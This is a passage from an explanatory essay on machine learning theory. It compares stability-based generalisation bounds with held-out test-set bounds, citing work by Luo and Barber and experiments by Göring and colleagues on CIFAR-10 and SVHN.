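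In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) show a related limit on measuring performance. It is easy to evaluate one trained model on held-out data but hard to evaluate the procedure that produced it. Assuming the procedure is stable doesn't remove the difficulty, unless it is so stable that the trained model hardly depends on the sample.

### Comparison with a held-out test set

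A stability bound may add little when a trained model is easy to evaluate on held-out data. Göring and colleagues measured disagreement on CIFAR-10 using the standard 10,000 test images, which have labels. With those labels, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the ResNet-50's error at 5.5% with 95% confidence. Their stability bound is 12.4% and requires training five more networks.

A stability bound lets us train on all the labelled data, which matters most when there are few examples, but the benefit may be small. With 500 examples, we could hold back 100 for testing and get an error margin of 0.12 at δ = 0.05. If we instead train on all 500 with a very stable procedure (γ = 1/n) and M = 1, the 2002 bound gives a margin of 0.17. Its margin is smaller than the test set's only if γ is below about 0.0012. However, the model trained on 400 examples may be somewhat worse, and the test set doesn't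 correct for that.

Stability is more useful when a model is trained on part of the data, tested, and then retrained on all of it. The test result covers only the first model, but the disagreement between the two models on unlabelled inputs limits how much worse the second can be. This is the last step of the bound by Göring and colleagues. The approach makes sense when labels are expensive and unlabelled inputs are plentiful.

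The other answer, from the first section, is that a test set doesn't explain why a model generalises. Göring and colleagues tried to show that their bound measures a cause of generalisation. They trained networks on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, with a penalty that pushed apart the representations of images in the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the classes matters, but it concerns the nearest-neighbour part of the bound. The theorem for regularised convex training explains why training is stable, because it derives β from the strength of the regularisation penalty, but a measured disagreement rate gives no such explanation.
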